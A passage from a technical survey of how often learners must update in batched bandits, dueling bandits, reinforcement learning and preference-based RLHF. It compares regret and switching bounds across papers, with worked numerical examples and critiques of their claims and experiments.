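A similar balancing argument gives a lower bound on the number of batches. Suppose the learner has $n$ labels when a batch of $m$ rounds begins. As in the argument for the query lower bound, it cannot reliably detect a gap of about $1/\sqrt n$, so on some problem it incurs regret of order $m/\sqrt n$ during the batch. To keep this regret below $\sqrt T$, the learner must limit the batch to about $\sqrt{Tn}$ rounds. The first batch is limited to about $\sqrt T$ rounds, so batch lengths cannot grow much faster than in the schedule above. The learner therefore needs on the order of $\log\log T$ batches.

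Zhang and colleagues prove lower bounds that match their upper bounds up to logarithmic factors for every number of batches. The lower bounds hold even when the learner chooses each batch length from earlier results.

### Batched dueling bandits

Regret of order $\sqrt T$ is a worst-case target. If the gaps between actions stay fixed as $T$ grows, a learner that updates constantly can achieve regret of order $\log T$. In *Batched Dueling Bandits*, Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan (2022) study how many batches are needed to achieve this lower regret when the feedback consists of comparisons.

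In their problem, the learner has $K$ actions without features, and the best action beats action $j$ with probability $\tfrac12+\epsilon_j$. A round's regret is the average $\epsilon$ of its two actions. The simplest of their algorithms, PCOMP, compares every surviving pair $q$ times in the first batch, $q^2$ times in the second and so on, with $q=T^{1/B}$ for $B$ batches. After each batch, it drops every action that loses to another by more than chance could explain. The size of a batch depends on how many actions have survived, so this is a count of adaptively chosen batches. The regret is at most of order

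$$\frac{K^2\,T^{1/B}\log T}{\epsilon_{\min}},$$

where $\epsilon_{\min}$ is the smallest nonzero gap.

The number of comparisons per pair grows by a factor of $q = T^{1/B}$ from one batch to the next. With ten answers, a million rounds and six batches, PCOMP compares each pair 10, 100, 1,000 and then 10,000 times. If the best answer beats another 60% of the time, about 2,000 comparisons of the two are enough to drop the worse one. After the batch of 1,000, PCOMP will often keep the worse answer and compare the pair another 10,000 times. With 20 batches, $q$ is about 2, which removes most of this waste.

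The bound is loose. If the best of the ten answers beats each of the others 60% of the time, the exact bound drops below the trivial one only after about 1.3 million rounds, even with 20 batches.

The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of actions $K$. Agarwal and colleagues avoid comparing all of them by comparing every action with a random sample of about $\sqrt K$ actions. For 100 actions, this means roughly 950 pairs instead of 4,950. The method requires that an action beat a much worse one at least as often as it beats a slightly worse one, and that the gap between two actions be no larger than the sum of their gaps to any action ranked between them. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions.

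They also prove that with $B$ batches, every algorithm has regret of at least order $K\,T^{1/B}/(B^2\epsilon_{\min})$ on some problem. For this bound to grow no faster than a power of $\log T$, $B$ must be at least of order $\log T/\log\log T$. Updating about $\log T$ times is therefore close to the minimum needed for logarithmic regret with fixed gaps, but far more than needed for $\sqrt T$ regret. The hard problems in their proof satisfy the two consistency conditions but need not follow the Bradley–Terry model, which is a narrower class.

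The two targets need different schedules even with two batches. If the batches grow by equal factors, the first one has 1,000 of a million rounds. An answer with a gap of 0.03 may still be in use after that batch and then add about 30,000 to the regret over the rest of the run, three times the balanced schedule's regret of 10,000. But if all gaps are 0.3, the short first batch adds about 300 to the regret, while the balanced schedule's first batch adds about 3,000.

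### Policy switches in reinforcement learning

In *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost*, Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2022) count policy switches instead of batches. They study reinforcement learning with observed rewards, $S$ states, $A$ actions and trajectories of $H$ steps. Their $T$ is the number of individual steps, not trajectories.

Treating each policy as one action on a list would give a very poor bound. With ten states, two actions and ten steps, there are $2^{100}$ policies that choose a fixed action for each state and step, and both the regret and the number of switches would depend on that number. The algorithm of Qiao and colleagues, APEVE, instead estimates the transition probabilities, which allows it to evaluate every policy from the same data. It works in stages, whose lengths follow the exponents $1-2^{-k}$ and which it fixes before the start:

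1. It explores the problem one step of the trajectory at a time, to find out which states the surviving policies can reach. It merges those that they rarely reach into a single artificial state, since it could never collect enough data about them and they hardly affect any policy's value.
2. It collects more data to estimate the remaining transition probabilities accurately.
3. It drops every policy whose estimated value is clearly below the best.

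There are only about $\log\log T$ stages, but each needs many different policies to reach all combinations of step, state and action, so the number of switches is of order $HSA\log\log T$. In the example, $HSA$ is 200. Qiao and colleagues prove that regret of order $\sqrt T$ requires this many switches, and that any regret growing more slowly than $T$ requires order $HSA$. Their hard problem behaves like a bandit with about $HSA$ actions, and trying each one takes a different policy. The argument depends on policies being deterministic, because one randomised policy could try every action in an ordinary bandit without switching.

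Fewer switches can come with higher regret. APEVE has a regret bound of order $\sqrt{H^4S^2AT}$. UCB-Advantage, an earlier algorithm that makes on the order of $\log T$ switches, has a bound of order $\sqrt{H^2SAT}$, which is about 32 times smaller in the example.

A tabular problem is a linear problem with one feature for each state-action pair, so $d=SA$. The tabular lower bound therefore implies that an algorithm for linear problems needs on the order of $dH\log\log T$ switches in the worst case. Qiao and colleagues list a 2021 algorithm by Gao and colleagues that uses $dH\log T$ switches, leaving a gap between $\log\log T$ and $\log T$.

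| Problem | Target regret | What the bound counts | Enough, order of | Necessary, order of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling bandit with fixed gaps | Power of $\log T$ | Batches chosen adaptively | $\log T$ | $\log T/\log\log T$ |
| Linear contextual bandit | $\sqrt{dT}$ | Batches, each length set at its start | $\log\log T$ | $\log\log T$ |
| Tabular reinforcement learning | $\sqrt T$ | Policy switches, schedule fixed in advance | $HSA\log\log T$ | $HSA\log\log T$ |
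| Linear reinforcement learning | $\sqrt T$ | Policy switches, timed by the data | $dH\log T$ | $dH\log\log T$ |

A lower bound on batches does not imply one on switches, because a learner can run one policy for a long time while checking the data after every trajectory. The converse also fails, because a batch can contain many policies, as it does in LRPO-OD.

### Which lower bounds carry over to preferences

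Most of these lower bounds are for learners that observe rewards. Wang and colleagues point out that a learner that observes rewards can always reconstruct preferences from them. Learning from preferences therefore can't be easier than learning from the rewards that generate them. This argument gives a lower bound on updates only if the reconstruction also works within the same batches.

In one-step problems, any preference learner that uses $M$ batches can be simulated with reward feedback. For each comparison the learner requests, the simulation plays both actions and observes their rewards, each with independent noise from a Gumbel distribution. It reports the action with the higher observed reward as the preferred one. The difference of two independent Gumbel variables has a logistic distribution, so the reports follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The learner needs no labels until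 the end of a batch, so the simulation needs no rewards before then either.

This gives a reward learner that uses $M$ batches and takes $2T$ actions. Its regret is twice the preference learner's, where the preference learner's regret in each round is the average over its two actions. The bandit lower bound for $M$ batches applies to the reward learner, so the preference learner's regret can't be much lower than that bound either. This argument requires the bandit bound to hold for Gumbel noise, which should only affect constants, because a small shift in a Gumbel distribution is about as hard to detect as the same shift in a standard Gaussian.

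Online RLHF therefore needs at least order $\log\log T$ updates to achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$, and LRPO-OD uses $d\log T$. LRPO-OD can't avoid this lower bound by changing its exploring policy within a batch. If the actions are on a fixed list, the learner can make all its random draws at the start of the batch, because it learns nothing about which action is better until the labels arrive.

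The bound on switches does not transfer as easily. Suppose a preference learner keeps the same two policies for 1,000 rounds but checks each label as it arrives. A reward learner that simulates it has to alternate between the two policies, which takes about 2,000 switches instead of a few. If the preference learner can check the labels at the end, the reward learner can run one policy 1,000 times and then the other. The transfer therefore works for learners that postpone checking their labels, but not for those that only keep their policies fixed.

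Conversely, a reward algorithm with few batches does not automatically yield a preference algorithm with few batches. The interface that Wang and colleagues place between the judge and the reward algorithm pauses for labels whenever a reward is too uncertain. Their bound on total queries, divided by the number of queries per pause, gives on the order of $d$ pauses for linear rewards, up to logarithmic factors. A reward algorithm with five batches could therefore need dozens of labelling sessions. Their guarantee also concerns the final policy rather than regret.

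### Eliminating whole policies

Eliminating policies might let LRPO-OD use only $\log\log T$ updates, but the computation could be infeasible. APEVE, which eliminates policies, checks each surviving policy in turn in step 3 of its published pseudocode. At a billion checks per second, checking $2^{100}$ policies would take about 40 trillion years. APEVE's theorem bounds the number of policy switches but not the computing time.

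An RL oracle does not solve this problem. It returns one good policy for one reward function, but a design needs a varied set of policies, none of which is clearly bad. Finding the surviving policy about which the learner is most uncertain requires maximising a convex function over policies, the same hard problem that optimistic methods must solve. Computing a policy's average features exactly also requires knowing the transition probabilities.

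Experimental design is sometimes possible even when the list of options is very long. *Experimental Design for Regret Minimization in Linear Bandits*, by Wagenmaker, Katz-Samuels and Jamieson, gives a design-based algorithm for choosing combinations, such as the roads that make up a route. It needs only a subroutine that finds the best combination under given weights, which is similar to an RL oracle. However, the result assumes the learner observes a separate reward for each part of the combination, while a preference label gives only one bit about two whole trajectories.

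LRPO-OD avoids the list of survivors by drawing reward parameters at random, so it can't safely use the five-batch schedule. Random draws don't ensure, as a design does, that every direction that matters gets a share of the labels. Suppose only 10 of the first 10,000 comparisons differ in some feature, but the next estimate makes this feature look important. The policies may then rely on a poorly tested weight throughout the next batch, which could last 100,000 rounds. The determinant rule guards against this. It is unclear whether another algorithm for general Markov decision processes could keep the computational advantages of random draws with only $\log\log T$ updates.

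### The claim to be first

In the June 2025 preprint, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, LRPO-OD is the first approach to allow parallel queries in online preference-based reinforcement learning, even in the simple case of dueling bandits. This is incorrect for dueling bandits, because Agarwal and colleagues published batched algorithms in February 2022 in which all labels of a batch arrive at once. The preprint does not cite their work, which they described as the first on batched dueling bandits.

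The claim is also doubtful as worded for reinforcement learning. The 2023 interface of Wang and colleagues requests its $m$ labels on a pair together, and they mention the limited number of batches as an advantage. LRPO-OD goes further because its batches contain many different comparisons and its theorem bounds the regret in general Markov decision processes. The claim would be easier to defend if it were limited to the combination of these two features.

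The preprint claims to be first only in the section describing the algorithm. Neither its abstract nor that of the NeurIPS version makes the claim, though the NeurIPS abstract mentions parallel queries. Anyone citing the claim should check the same section of the NeurIPS version and narrow the claim to account for the 2022 work.

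## Few large batches for a good final policy or a KL-regularised objective

Regret depends on every policy the learner runs. A team that trains in a simulator, or shows draft answers only to paid annotators, may care only about the policy it deploys at the end. One labelling session can then be enough. Language-model teams usually also add a penalty to the objective for moving away from a reference policy, which reduces the number of batches needed for low regret.

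### One batch at the end

The suboptimality of a final policy $\hat\pi$ is its shortfall in value,

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi)=V^*-V^{\hat\pi}.$$

A learner that runs policies worth one unit less than the best for 1,000 rounds and then returns the best policy has a suboptimality of 0 and a regret of 1,000. Conversely, low regret does not guarantee a good last policy, because the last exploring policy of LRPO-OD may come from an unlucky draw. The team can instead pick a round at random and deploy one of its two policies, also at random. The expected suboptimality of the deployed policy is $R(T)/T$, so a regret bound of order $\sqrt{\kappa d^3T}$ becomes a suboptimality bound of order $\sqrt{\kappa d^3/T}$.

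Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove a bound of the same order for a variant of RPO that makes no attempt to keep regret low. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\mathrm{SubOpt}(\hat\pi)\le O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\kappa d^3}{T}\log^3\!\Big(\frac{dT}{\delta}\Big)}\right).$$

This guarantee holds for the policy that the algorithm returns, not just on average over a randomly chosen policy. These results leave open whether one algorithm can combine such a guarantee with low regret.

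The variant centres its random draws at zero instead of at the estimate:

$$\tilde\theta_t\sim\mathcal N\big(0,\;\beta_t^2V_t^{-1}\big).$$

As before, the learner trains a policy for the draw and compares it with the previous round's policy. The matrix $V_t$ depends only on trajectory features and the radius $\beta_t$ only on the round number, so the learner would run the same policies whatever the judges preferred. The published pseudocode requests a label in every round, but the algorithm doesn't use the labels until the end. The learner can therefore run all $T$ rounds, send out every comparison in one batch, and then compute the $T$ reward estimates it would have had during the rounds. It trains the final policy for the average of these estimates.

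This argument shows why exploration works without labels and why a single fit to all the data would do as well as the average. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy the oracle trains for the last estimate, and $\pi^*$ the best policy. Since $\theta^*$ lies in the ellipsoid, the suboptimality of $\hat\pi$ is at most $\beta\,\|\phi(\pi^*)-\phi(\hat\pi)\|_{V^{-1}}$ plus the oracle's tolerance. The final $V$ is at least as large as every earlier $V_t$, so this norm is no larger than the same norm in any earlier round. Let $U_t$ be the greatest uncertainty, in round $t$, about how any policy differs from the comparison policy. By the triangle inequality, the final norm is at most $2U_t$ for every $t$.

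The geometric argument for optimism now applies to an ellipsoid around zero. With probability at least 8.6%, the draw makes some policy look better than the comparison policy by at least $\beta U_t$. A draw of typical size can do this only if the uncertainty about the trained policy is at least about $U_t/\sqrt d$. The uncertainties of the pairs the learner runs add up to at most order $\sqrt{dT}$, so the average $U_t$ is at most of order $d/\sqrt T$. Multiplying this by the radius, which is of order $\sqrt{\kappa d}$, gives $\sqrt{\kappa d^3/T}$.

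With an exact oracle, the learner does not need to know $\beta_t$ while it explores, because multiplying a reward function by a positive constant does not change its optimal policy. Overly wide draws caused by a large $\kappa$ are therefore no longer a problem. Learning a good final policy still takes more labels when $\kappa$ is large.

The disadvantage is that regret can grow linearly with $T$. Suppose the reward has one feature, with true weight 1, and a policy can give that feature any average value from $-1$ to 1. Half of all draws are negative, so the learner runs the worst possible policy in half the rounds, and its regret averages 1 per round however long it runs. That much regret is acceptable in a simulator but not when the policies control a car on a real road.

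The bound guarantees a suboptimality of $\varepsilon$ after on the order of $\kappa d^3/\varepsilon^2$ rounds. With ten features, $BLH=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is about 950,000 rounds, even without logarithms and constants. Each round still needs an oracle call. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues compare their bound with the $\kappa^2d^3/\varepsilon^2$ queries of Wang and colleagues, about 9 million in this example.

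With exploration that needs no labels, a robot manufacturer could also collect one set of trajectories in simulation and have each owner label them. The guarantee then holds for each owner separately, but each would have to supply a full set of labels, which limits the idea to problems with few features.

### The penalty for leaving a reference policy

A language model that maximises an estimated reward without restraint tends to exploit the estimate's errors, for example by repeating phrases that the reward model happens to like. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_0$, usually the model before RLHF. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, analyse this objective for a model that receives a prompt $x$ and returns an answer $a$:

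$$J(\pi)=\mathbb E_x\Big[\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}\,r^*(x,a)-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

Here $r^*$ is the true reward and $\eta>0$ is the weight of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(a|x)/\pi_0(a|x))$ over answers drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two policies agree and large when $\pi$ often gives answers that $\pi_0$ rarely gives.

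The best policy under this objective has a simple form,

$$\pi^*(a|x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a|x)\,e^{r^*(x,a)/\eta}.$$

If the reference policy gives two answers equally often and one is better by 0.1, the best policy chooses the better answer 73% of the time at $\eta=0.1$ and more than 99.99% of the time at $\eta=0.01$.

Regret under this objective is the shortfall from the maximum of $J$, so a policy can have zero regret without earning the highest reward. If the reference policy gives the best answer to a prompt with probability 1/1,000, always giving that answer incurs a KL penalty of $6.9\,\eta$. The policy that maximises $J$ can therefore earn up to $6.9\,\eta$ less than the highest reward, or 0.69 less at $\eta=0.1$.

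### Why the loss becomes quadratic

Without the penalty, a learner picks the answer with the highest estimated reward. If the better of two answers has a reward 0.19 higher and the estimate of that difference is wrong by 0.2, the learner may pick the worse answer and lose 0.19. In the worst case, the loss is about as large as the estimation error.

With the penalty, the policy changes smoothly as the estimate changes. A lemma of Xiong and colleagues, applied to the true reward, gives

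$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi)=\eta\,\mathbb E_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big).$$

Let $\hat\pi$ be the best policy for an estimated reward $\hat r$. Expanding the divergence between $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^*$ to second order, with the exact form of the remainder, gives

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\frac{1}{2\eta}\,\mathbb E_x\big[\mathrm{Var}\big(\hat r-r^*\big)\big].$$

The variance is over answers to the prompt, drawn from a policy between $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^*$. There is no linear term because $\pi^*$ is a smooth maximum of $J$, so small changes to the policy near $\pi^*$ have almost no effect on $J$.

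Suppose that two answers are equally good and equally likely under $\pi_0$, and that $\eta=1$. If the learner overestimates the first answer's reward relative to the second's by 0.2, it gives the first answer 55% of the time and loses 0.005 in the KL-regularised objective. If it overestimates by 0.1, it loses a quarter as much.

The quadratic bound helps only once the estimation error is smaller than about $\eta$. For larger errors, the usual linear bound is lower. If the error after $n$ labels is $1/\sqrt n$, the quadratic bound starts to help after about 100 labels for $\eta=0.1$ and 10,000 for $\eta=0.01$.

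### What this does to the value of updates

With KL regularisation, the loss per round after $n$ labels is of order $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. A learner that updates every round has total regret of order $\log T$. So does one that doubles its batch length each time, because a batch of $n$ rounds after $n$ labels adds a constant amount of regret. With $M$ batches, the best schedule makes each batch $T^{1/M}$ times as long as the last, and each then adds regret of order $T^{1/M}$. The table compares this schedule with the balanced schedules for the unregularised problem over a million rounds, leaving out $d$, $\kappa$ and $\eta$.

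| Batches | Regret per batch without penalty | Regret per batch with penalty | Labels needed with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 100 | 10,100 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 32 | 33,000 |

With the KL penalty, two batches achieve lower regret than four do without it. Each further update also reduces regret by a larger factor than it would without the penalty, but there is less regret left to reduce. A third batch reduces regret by about 900 with the penalty and 7,300 without it.

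Postponing updates by the determinant rule can also increase a quadratic loss by a larger factor than a linear one. Under the rule, the uncertainty about a comparison can be up to $\sqrt{1+C}$ times what it would be with immediate updates, so a quadratic loss can be up to $1+C$ times as large. For $C=1$, this is a factor of 2, compared with 1.41 for a linear loss, although the total quadratic loss is much smaller.

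### Greedy sampling and explore-then-commit

Lee and colleagues show that the quadratic effect occurs for any strongly convex penalty (one that curves upwards at least as fast as a quadratic function), not just the KL penalty. They model preferences with a matrix of rank $2r$ acting on $d$ features. They study two methods, assuming for both that the data cover all features.

Greedy sampling always runs the best policy for the current estimate and relies on the penalty to keep that policy varied. Its regret is at most of order

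$$\min\Big(\frac{d^4\log^2T}{\eta},\;d^2\sqrt T\Big).$$

Explore-then-commit gathers data for a fixed number of rounds, fits the model once and keeps the resulting policy for the rest of the run. Its regret is at most of order

$$\min\Big(\sqrt{rT/\eta},\;r^{1/3}T^{2/3}\Big).$$

Both formulas omit some logarithmic factors and use $\eta$ for the penalty weight, whereas Lee and colleagues use $\eta$ for its inverse. The explore-then-commit rates come from balancing the regret of the two phases. Exploring for $n$ rounds adds regret of order $n$, and committing adds $T$ times the remaining loss per round, which is of order $r/(\eta n)$ with the quadratic bound and $\sqrt{r/n}$ without it. The best choices are $n=\sqrt{rT/\eta}$ and $n=r^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, respectively.

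The bound for greedy sampling grows more slowly with $T$, but the bound for explore-then-commit is lower for realistic numbers. With $d=10$, $r=1$, $\eta=0.1$ and a million rounds, the bound is of order 100,000 for greedy sampling and 3,200 for explore-then-commit. Greedy sampling has the lower bound only after more than $10^{15}$ rounds. The factor $d^4$ may be loose, so these bounds don't show that greedy sampling performs worse in practice. But a team with ten features has no theoretical reason to prefer constant updating to a single labelling session of about 3,200 comparisons.

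The coverage assumption matters for both methods. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the best regularised policy gives each answer at least $e^{-1/\eta}$ times as often as the reference policy does. This factor is 37% at $\eta=1$ but only 1/22,000 at $\eta=0.1$. With a weak penalty, greedy sampling may therefore almost stop producing answers whose rewards are underestimated.

### Two-stage sampling

The reference policy may also rarely produce the answers that the best policy prefers. Labels on its answers then provide little information about the answers that matter. Zhao and colleagues proposed two-stage sampling in another 2024 paper to address this. The learner gathers comparisons from the reference policy and fits a reward, then gathers a second batch from the resulting policy and fits the reward again.

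A calculation for linear rewards shows the benefit. Let $\Sigma_0$ be the average of $xx^\top$ over pairs of answers from the reference policy, and let $D$ be the largest value of $x^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}x$ over all possible pairs. $D$ is at least $d$, and it is large if some pairs differ in ways that the reference policy's answers rarely do. After $n$ labels on reference answers, the squared error for any pair is at most of order $\kappa dD/n$.

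If the learner only samples from the reference policy, the quadratic formula gives a loss of up to $\kappa dD/(\eta n)$. A loss of $\varepsilon$ thus takes on the order of $\kappa dD/(\eta\varepsilon)$ labels. With two stages, the first only has to bring the error below $\eta$, which takes about $\kappa dD/\eta^2$ labels. The fitted policy then gives every answer with a probability within a factor of $e$ of the best policy's. Labels in the second stage are therefore on the right answers, and $D$ no longer matters. The total is of order

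$$\kappa d\left(\frac{D}{\eta^2}+\frac{1}{\eta\varepsilon}\right).$$

For $D=100$, $\eta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the second factor is 20,000, compared with 1,000,000 when all the labels are on reference answers. The second batch saves 98% of the labels. It saves none if the target $\varepsilon$ is larger than $\eta$, because the first stage is already accurate enough.

### Iterations with a fixed batch size

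If the reference policy's answers never differ in some important direction, $D$ is infinite and the learner has to explore deliberately. The iterative method of Xiong and colleagues does this with two policies that have different tasks. In each iteration, the learner goes through the following steps:

1. It fits the reward to all labels so far and computes the best regularised policy for it, the main policy.
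2. It chooses a second policy, the enhancer, whose answers differ from the main policy's in the most uncertain way. The enhancer must stay close enough to the main policy that the penalty for the difference is no larger than the uncertainty.
3. It runs both policies on $m$ new prompts and has the $m$ comparisons labelled together.

The theorem prescribes a batch size of $m=\kappa^2d/\varepsilon^2$ and $N$ iterations, where $N\ge d\log N$. With high probability, at least one of the main policies is then within about $\varepsilon$ of the best. Xiong and colleagues suggest using a validation set to find out which one.

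For $d=10$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and weights of length at most 1, the paper's version of $\kappa$ is about 5.1, which gives 36 iterations of about 26,000 comparisons each, or 930,000 in total. The proof uses the determinant again, but with each batch treated as a single observation whose noise is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt m$. The determinant can grow in only $d$ directions, so after somewhat more than $d$ batches, there must have been an iteration in which the uncertainty was small even for the enhancer, and the main policy of that iteration is good.

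The number of iterations should grow like $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so a more accurate policy should need more batches as well as larger ones. The stated number does not depend on $\varepsilon$, which is slightly too optimistic because the proof sets $\lambda$ in proportion to $1/m$, and a smaller $\lambda$ lets the determinant grow more. With the unspecified constants set to 1, the number is about 60 for $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 110 for $\varepsilon=0.01$. According to Xiong and colleagues, the Claude and Llama 2 projects typically repeated the process weekly, so 60 iterations would take more than a year.

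Xiong and colleagues bound the loss by the estimation error itself and leave a negative KL term unused, so their total is $\kappa^2d^2/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons. Exploiting the quadratic loss would replace one factor of $1/\varepsilon$ in this total by $1/\eta$. The enhancer is also hard to compute, because it maximises uncertainty over policies and the uncertainty has no exact formula for neural networks. Xiong and colleagues suggest substitutes such as an earlier checkpoint of the model, a different sampling temperature, or the best of several answers according to a reward model.

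A team with good existing data can skip deliberate exploration and use the reference policy in place of the enhancer. The guarantee then depends on how well the existing and new data together cover the difference between the best policy and the reference. Llama 2's developers, for example, combined 1.5 million existing comparisons with 1.4 million new ones.

### What k comparisons per iteration buy

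Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration*, propose COPO, an algorithm that gives a bonus to answers unlike those already in the data. They prove a regret bound of order $\sqrt T$ for $T$ iterations with one comparison each. They also state that collecting $k$ comparisons per iteration improves the bound by a factor of $1/\sqrt k$.

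Here $T$ counts iterations, not comparisons. The regret sums the shortfall of one policy per iteration, however many answers that policy produces. At a fixed $T$, a larger $k$ means more labels, so $k=4$ halves the regret by using four times as much data. The table instead fixes the budget at 10,000 comparisons and omits $d$, $\kappa$ and logarithms.

| $k$ | Iterations $T$ | Regret over iterations, $\sqrt{T/k}$ | Average per iteration | Regret over comparisons, $k\sqrt{T/k}$ |
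|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |

The regret over iterations falls by a factor of 100, but only because the sum has a hundredth as many terms and each term stays the same on average. If every comparison counts as a round, as it does for LRPO-OD, the regret depends only on the number of labels, not on $k$. The advantage of $k=100$ is that the learner updates 100 times instead of 10,000.

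Even the stated factor cannot hold for every $k$. Suppose there are ten features and the answers in each iteration differ in only one of them. A million labels in the first iteration would give information about only one of the ten weights. Bai and colleagues prove only the case $k=1$, but the determinant argument shows what to expect for larger $k$. If all $k$ comparisons in an iteration have the same $x$, they multiply the determinant by $1+k\,x^\top V^{-1}x$. Iterations in which this factor is at most 2 add regret of order $d\sqrt{T/k}$. The factor can exceed 2 in only about $d\log(kT)$ iterations, but each of these can add the largest possible loss, however large $k$ is.

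Summed over all $n=kT$ labelled comparisons, the total is therefore of order $d\sqrt n+dk$. It stays of order $d\sqrt n$ as long as $k$ is at most about $\sqrt n$, the same limit as for fixed batches in linear bandits. For 10,000 comparisons, this means batches of up to about 100.

The proof for $k=1$ also has a gap. It sums the uncertainty about each policy's average features, but the design matrix grows with the difference between two answers from the same policy. If a policy always gives the same answer, this difference is zero and the uncertainty never shrinks, so the inequality in the proof fails. Comparing each new answer with one from a fixed reference policy would avoid this, because the learner would then observe the difference it needs to estimate.

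## How update frequency performs in experiments

Few experiments change only how often the learner updates. Most also change the exploration method, the choice of comparisons or the amount of data, so it is hard to tell how much of a result comes from update frequency. The test of LRPO-OD comes closest to isolating this effect, because it runs the same algorithm with and without lazy updates.

### The cart-pole test of LRPO-OD

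Schlaginhaufen and colleagues used a standard task in Isaac Lab, Nvidia's robot simulator, in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. They compared RPO, which updates in every iteration, with two algorithms that update lazily. LRPO labels every pair, while LRPO-OD selects which pairs to label.

Each run had 30 iterations with 30 steps of PPO training per iteration. In each iteration, the learner ran both policies five times for 150 steps, which gave five pairs and at most 150 queries per run. A program supplied the labels from the task's built-in reward. The lazy versions used $C=1$ and $\lambda=1$. Every version ran with 10 random seeds.

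All three versions came close to the reward PPO achieves when trained on the true reward. LRPO-OD had the highest reward and needed considerably fewer queries than the other two. The paper plots the rewards and query counts and ranks the versions in words.

The saving in queries must come from label selection, because lazy updating only changes when the judges see the pairs. Without selection, LRPO labels every pair in each finished batch, so it ends up with the same 150 labels as RPO, minus any for pairs left in an unfinished last batch.

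A second test used the variant that centres its random draws at zero. Its final policies were again competitive, and LRPO-OD again needed the fewest labels. However, the policies the variant ran during training performed poorly, as expected from the theory.

These runs used a smaller exploration radius than the regret theorem requires. The radius was $\beta_t=0.01+\max(1,\log t)$, which reaches 3.4 in the last iteration. The corrected formula gives a radius of at least 6.7 for $\delta=0.05$, even with a single feature and the smallest possible $\kappa$. The good results are therefore evidence for an algorithm with a smaller radius than the one in the theorem.

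The run is also too short to test the limit on updates. With five features, $X=2$ and 150 comparisons, the formula gives a limit of 34 updates, but an update could happen in only 30 iterations. Ten seeds are too few to test a guarantee that holds in 95% of runs. Even if all ten runs succeed, a failure rate of up to 26% can't be ruled out at the usual 95% confidence level. The plots show the median and the 0.2 to 0.8 quantile range, so one failed run out of ten would hardly be visible.

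Schlaginhaufen and colleagues contrast the 150 labels with the 4.9 million rewards that PPO receives when it trains on the true reward. The 4.9 million is apparently the product of 24 time steps, 4,096 parallel simulations and 50 training steps. RPO takes 900 training steps, so if each uses as much simulation as in the baseline, RPO needs 18 times as much in total. Using more simulation to reduce labelling is worthwhile in this simulator, where 30 iterations take under three minutes on one graphics card. At ten seconds per label, a person would need 25 minutes to provide 150 labels, so labelling would be the bottleneck. On a physical robot, the extra training could easily take longer than the labelling.

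A program supplied the labels, so the test does not cover annotators who tire, disagree or remember their earlier answers. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues list harder tasks and human or language-model feedback as future work.

### Switching rules in deep reinforcement learning

*A Benchmark for Low-Switching-Cost Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2021) tested rules like the determinant rule on much harder tasks, but with observed rewards. It trained neural networks on 56 Atari games, six simulated locomotion tasks (MuJoCo) and a simulator of sepsis treatment (GYMIC). The learner kept two copies of its policy, one that trained continuously on the incoming data and one that interacted with the environment. A rule decided when to replace the second copy with the first, so the experiment measured policy switches, not updates.

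They compared five rules:

- **Fixed interval:** switch every 1,000 steps.
- **Actions:** switch when the two copies choose sufficiently different actions on a sample of recent states.
- **Features:** switch when the last hidden layers of the two networks differ enough on such a sample.
- **Visits:** switch when the number of visits to some state–action pair reaches a power of two.
- **Information matrix:** switch when the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix like $V$ has doubled. The determinant proved too inaccurate to compute in these problems.

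A rule scores zero on a task if its reward is more than 20% worse than that of a learner that switches constantly. Otherwise, its score is the natural logarithm of the factor by which it reduces the number of switches. A score of 6.91 means 1,000 times fewer switches.

| Average score | Features | Fixed interval | Information matrix | Actions | Visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis simulator | 9.63 | 6.91 | 8.88 | 4.16 | 0 |
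| Atari games | 3.61 | 3.15 | 2.11 | 2.82 | 1.81 |
| Locomotion | 8.20 | 6.91 | 4.83 | 3.45 | 1.92 |

The fixed interval beat the information-based rules on the games and the locomotion tasks, although Xu and colleagues did not tune it. They chose the thresholds for the feature and action rules by a rough search, which gave those rules an advantage.

The sepsis result is weak evidence about the quality of the learned policies, because a random policy already averages 13 out of a possible 15. The score permits a 20% loss, so a learner that never switched would pass. The information-matrix rule scored higher than the fixed interval in this task only because it switched less often.

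The fixed interval always reduces switches by the same factor, so each game contributes either the full score or zero. Its average score of 3.15 therefore means that it stayed within the 20% tolerance in only about half of the games.

On the same data, the determinant rule would have switched at least as often as the smallest-eigenvalue rule. Adding data never lowers any eigenvalue, so whenever the smallest one doubles, the determinant has at least doubled too. Extra switches might have preserved more reward, but using the determinant would not have reduced the information-based rule's switch count.

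The visit rule failed because it switches on the first visit to a pair, since one is a power of two, and in a large state space almost every visit can be a first visit. In the sepsis simulator, it switched about as often as the unrestricted learner.

The fixed interval's good result is consistent with the earlier one-feature example, in which updating every 100 rounds did badly, because those batches were a tenth of the run. In the Atari experiment, 1,000 steps are a tiny part of the 3 million total and less than its square root, about 1,700. Fixed batches below $\sqrt T$ are also harmless in the theory of linear bandits, although that theory does not cover these networks.

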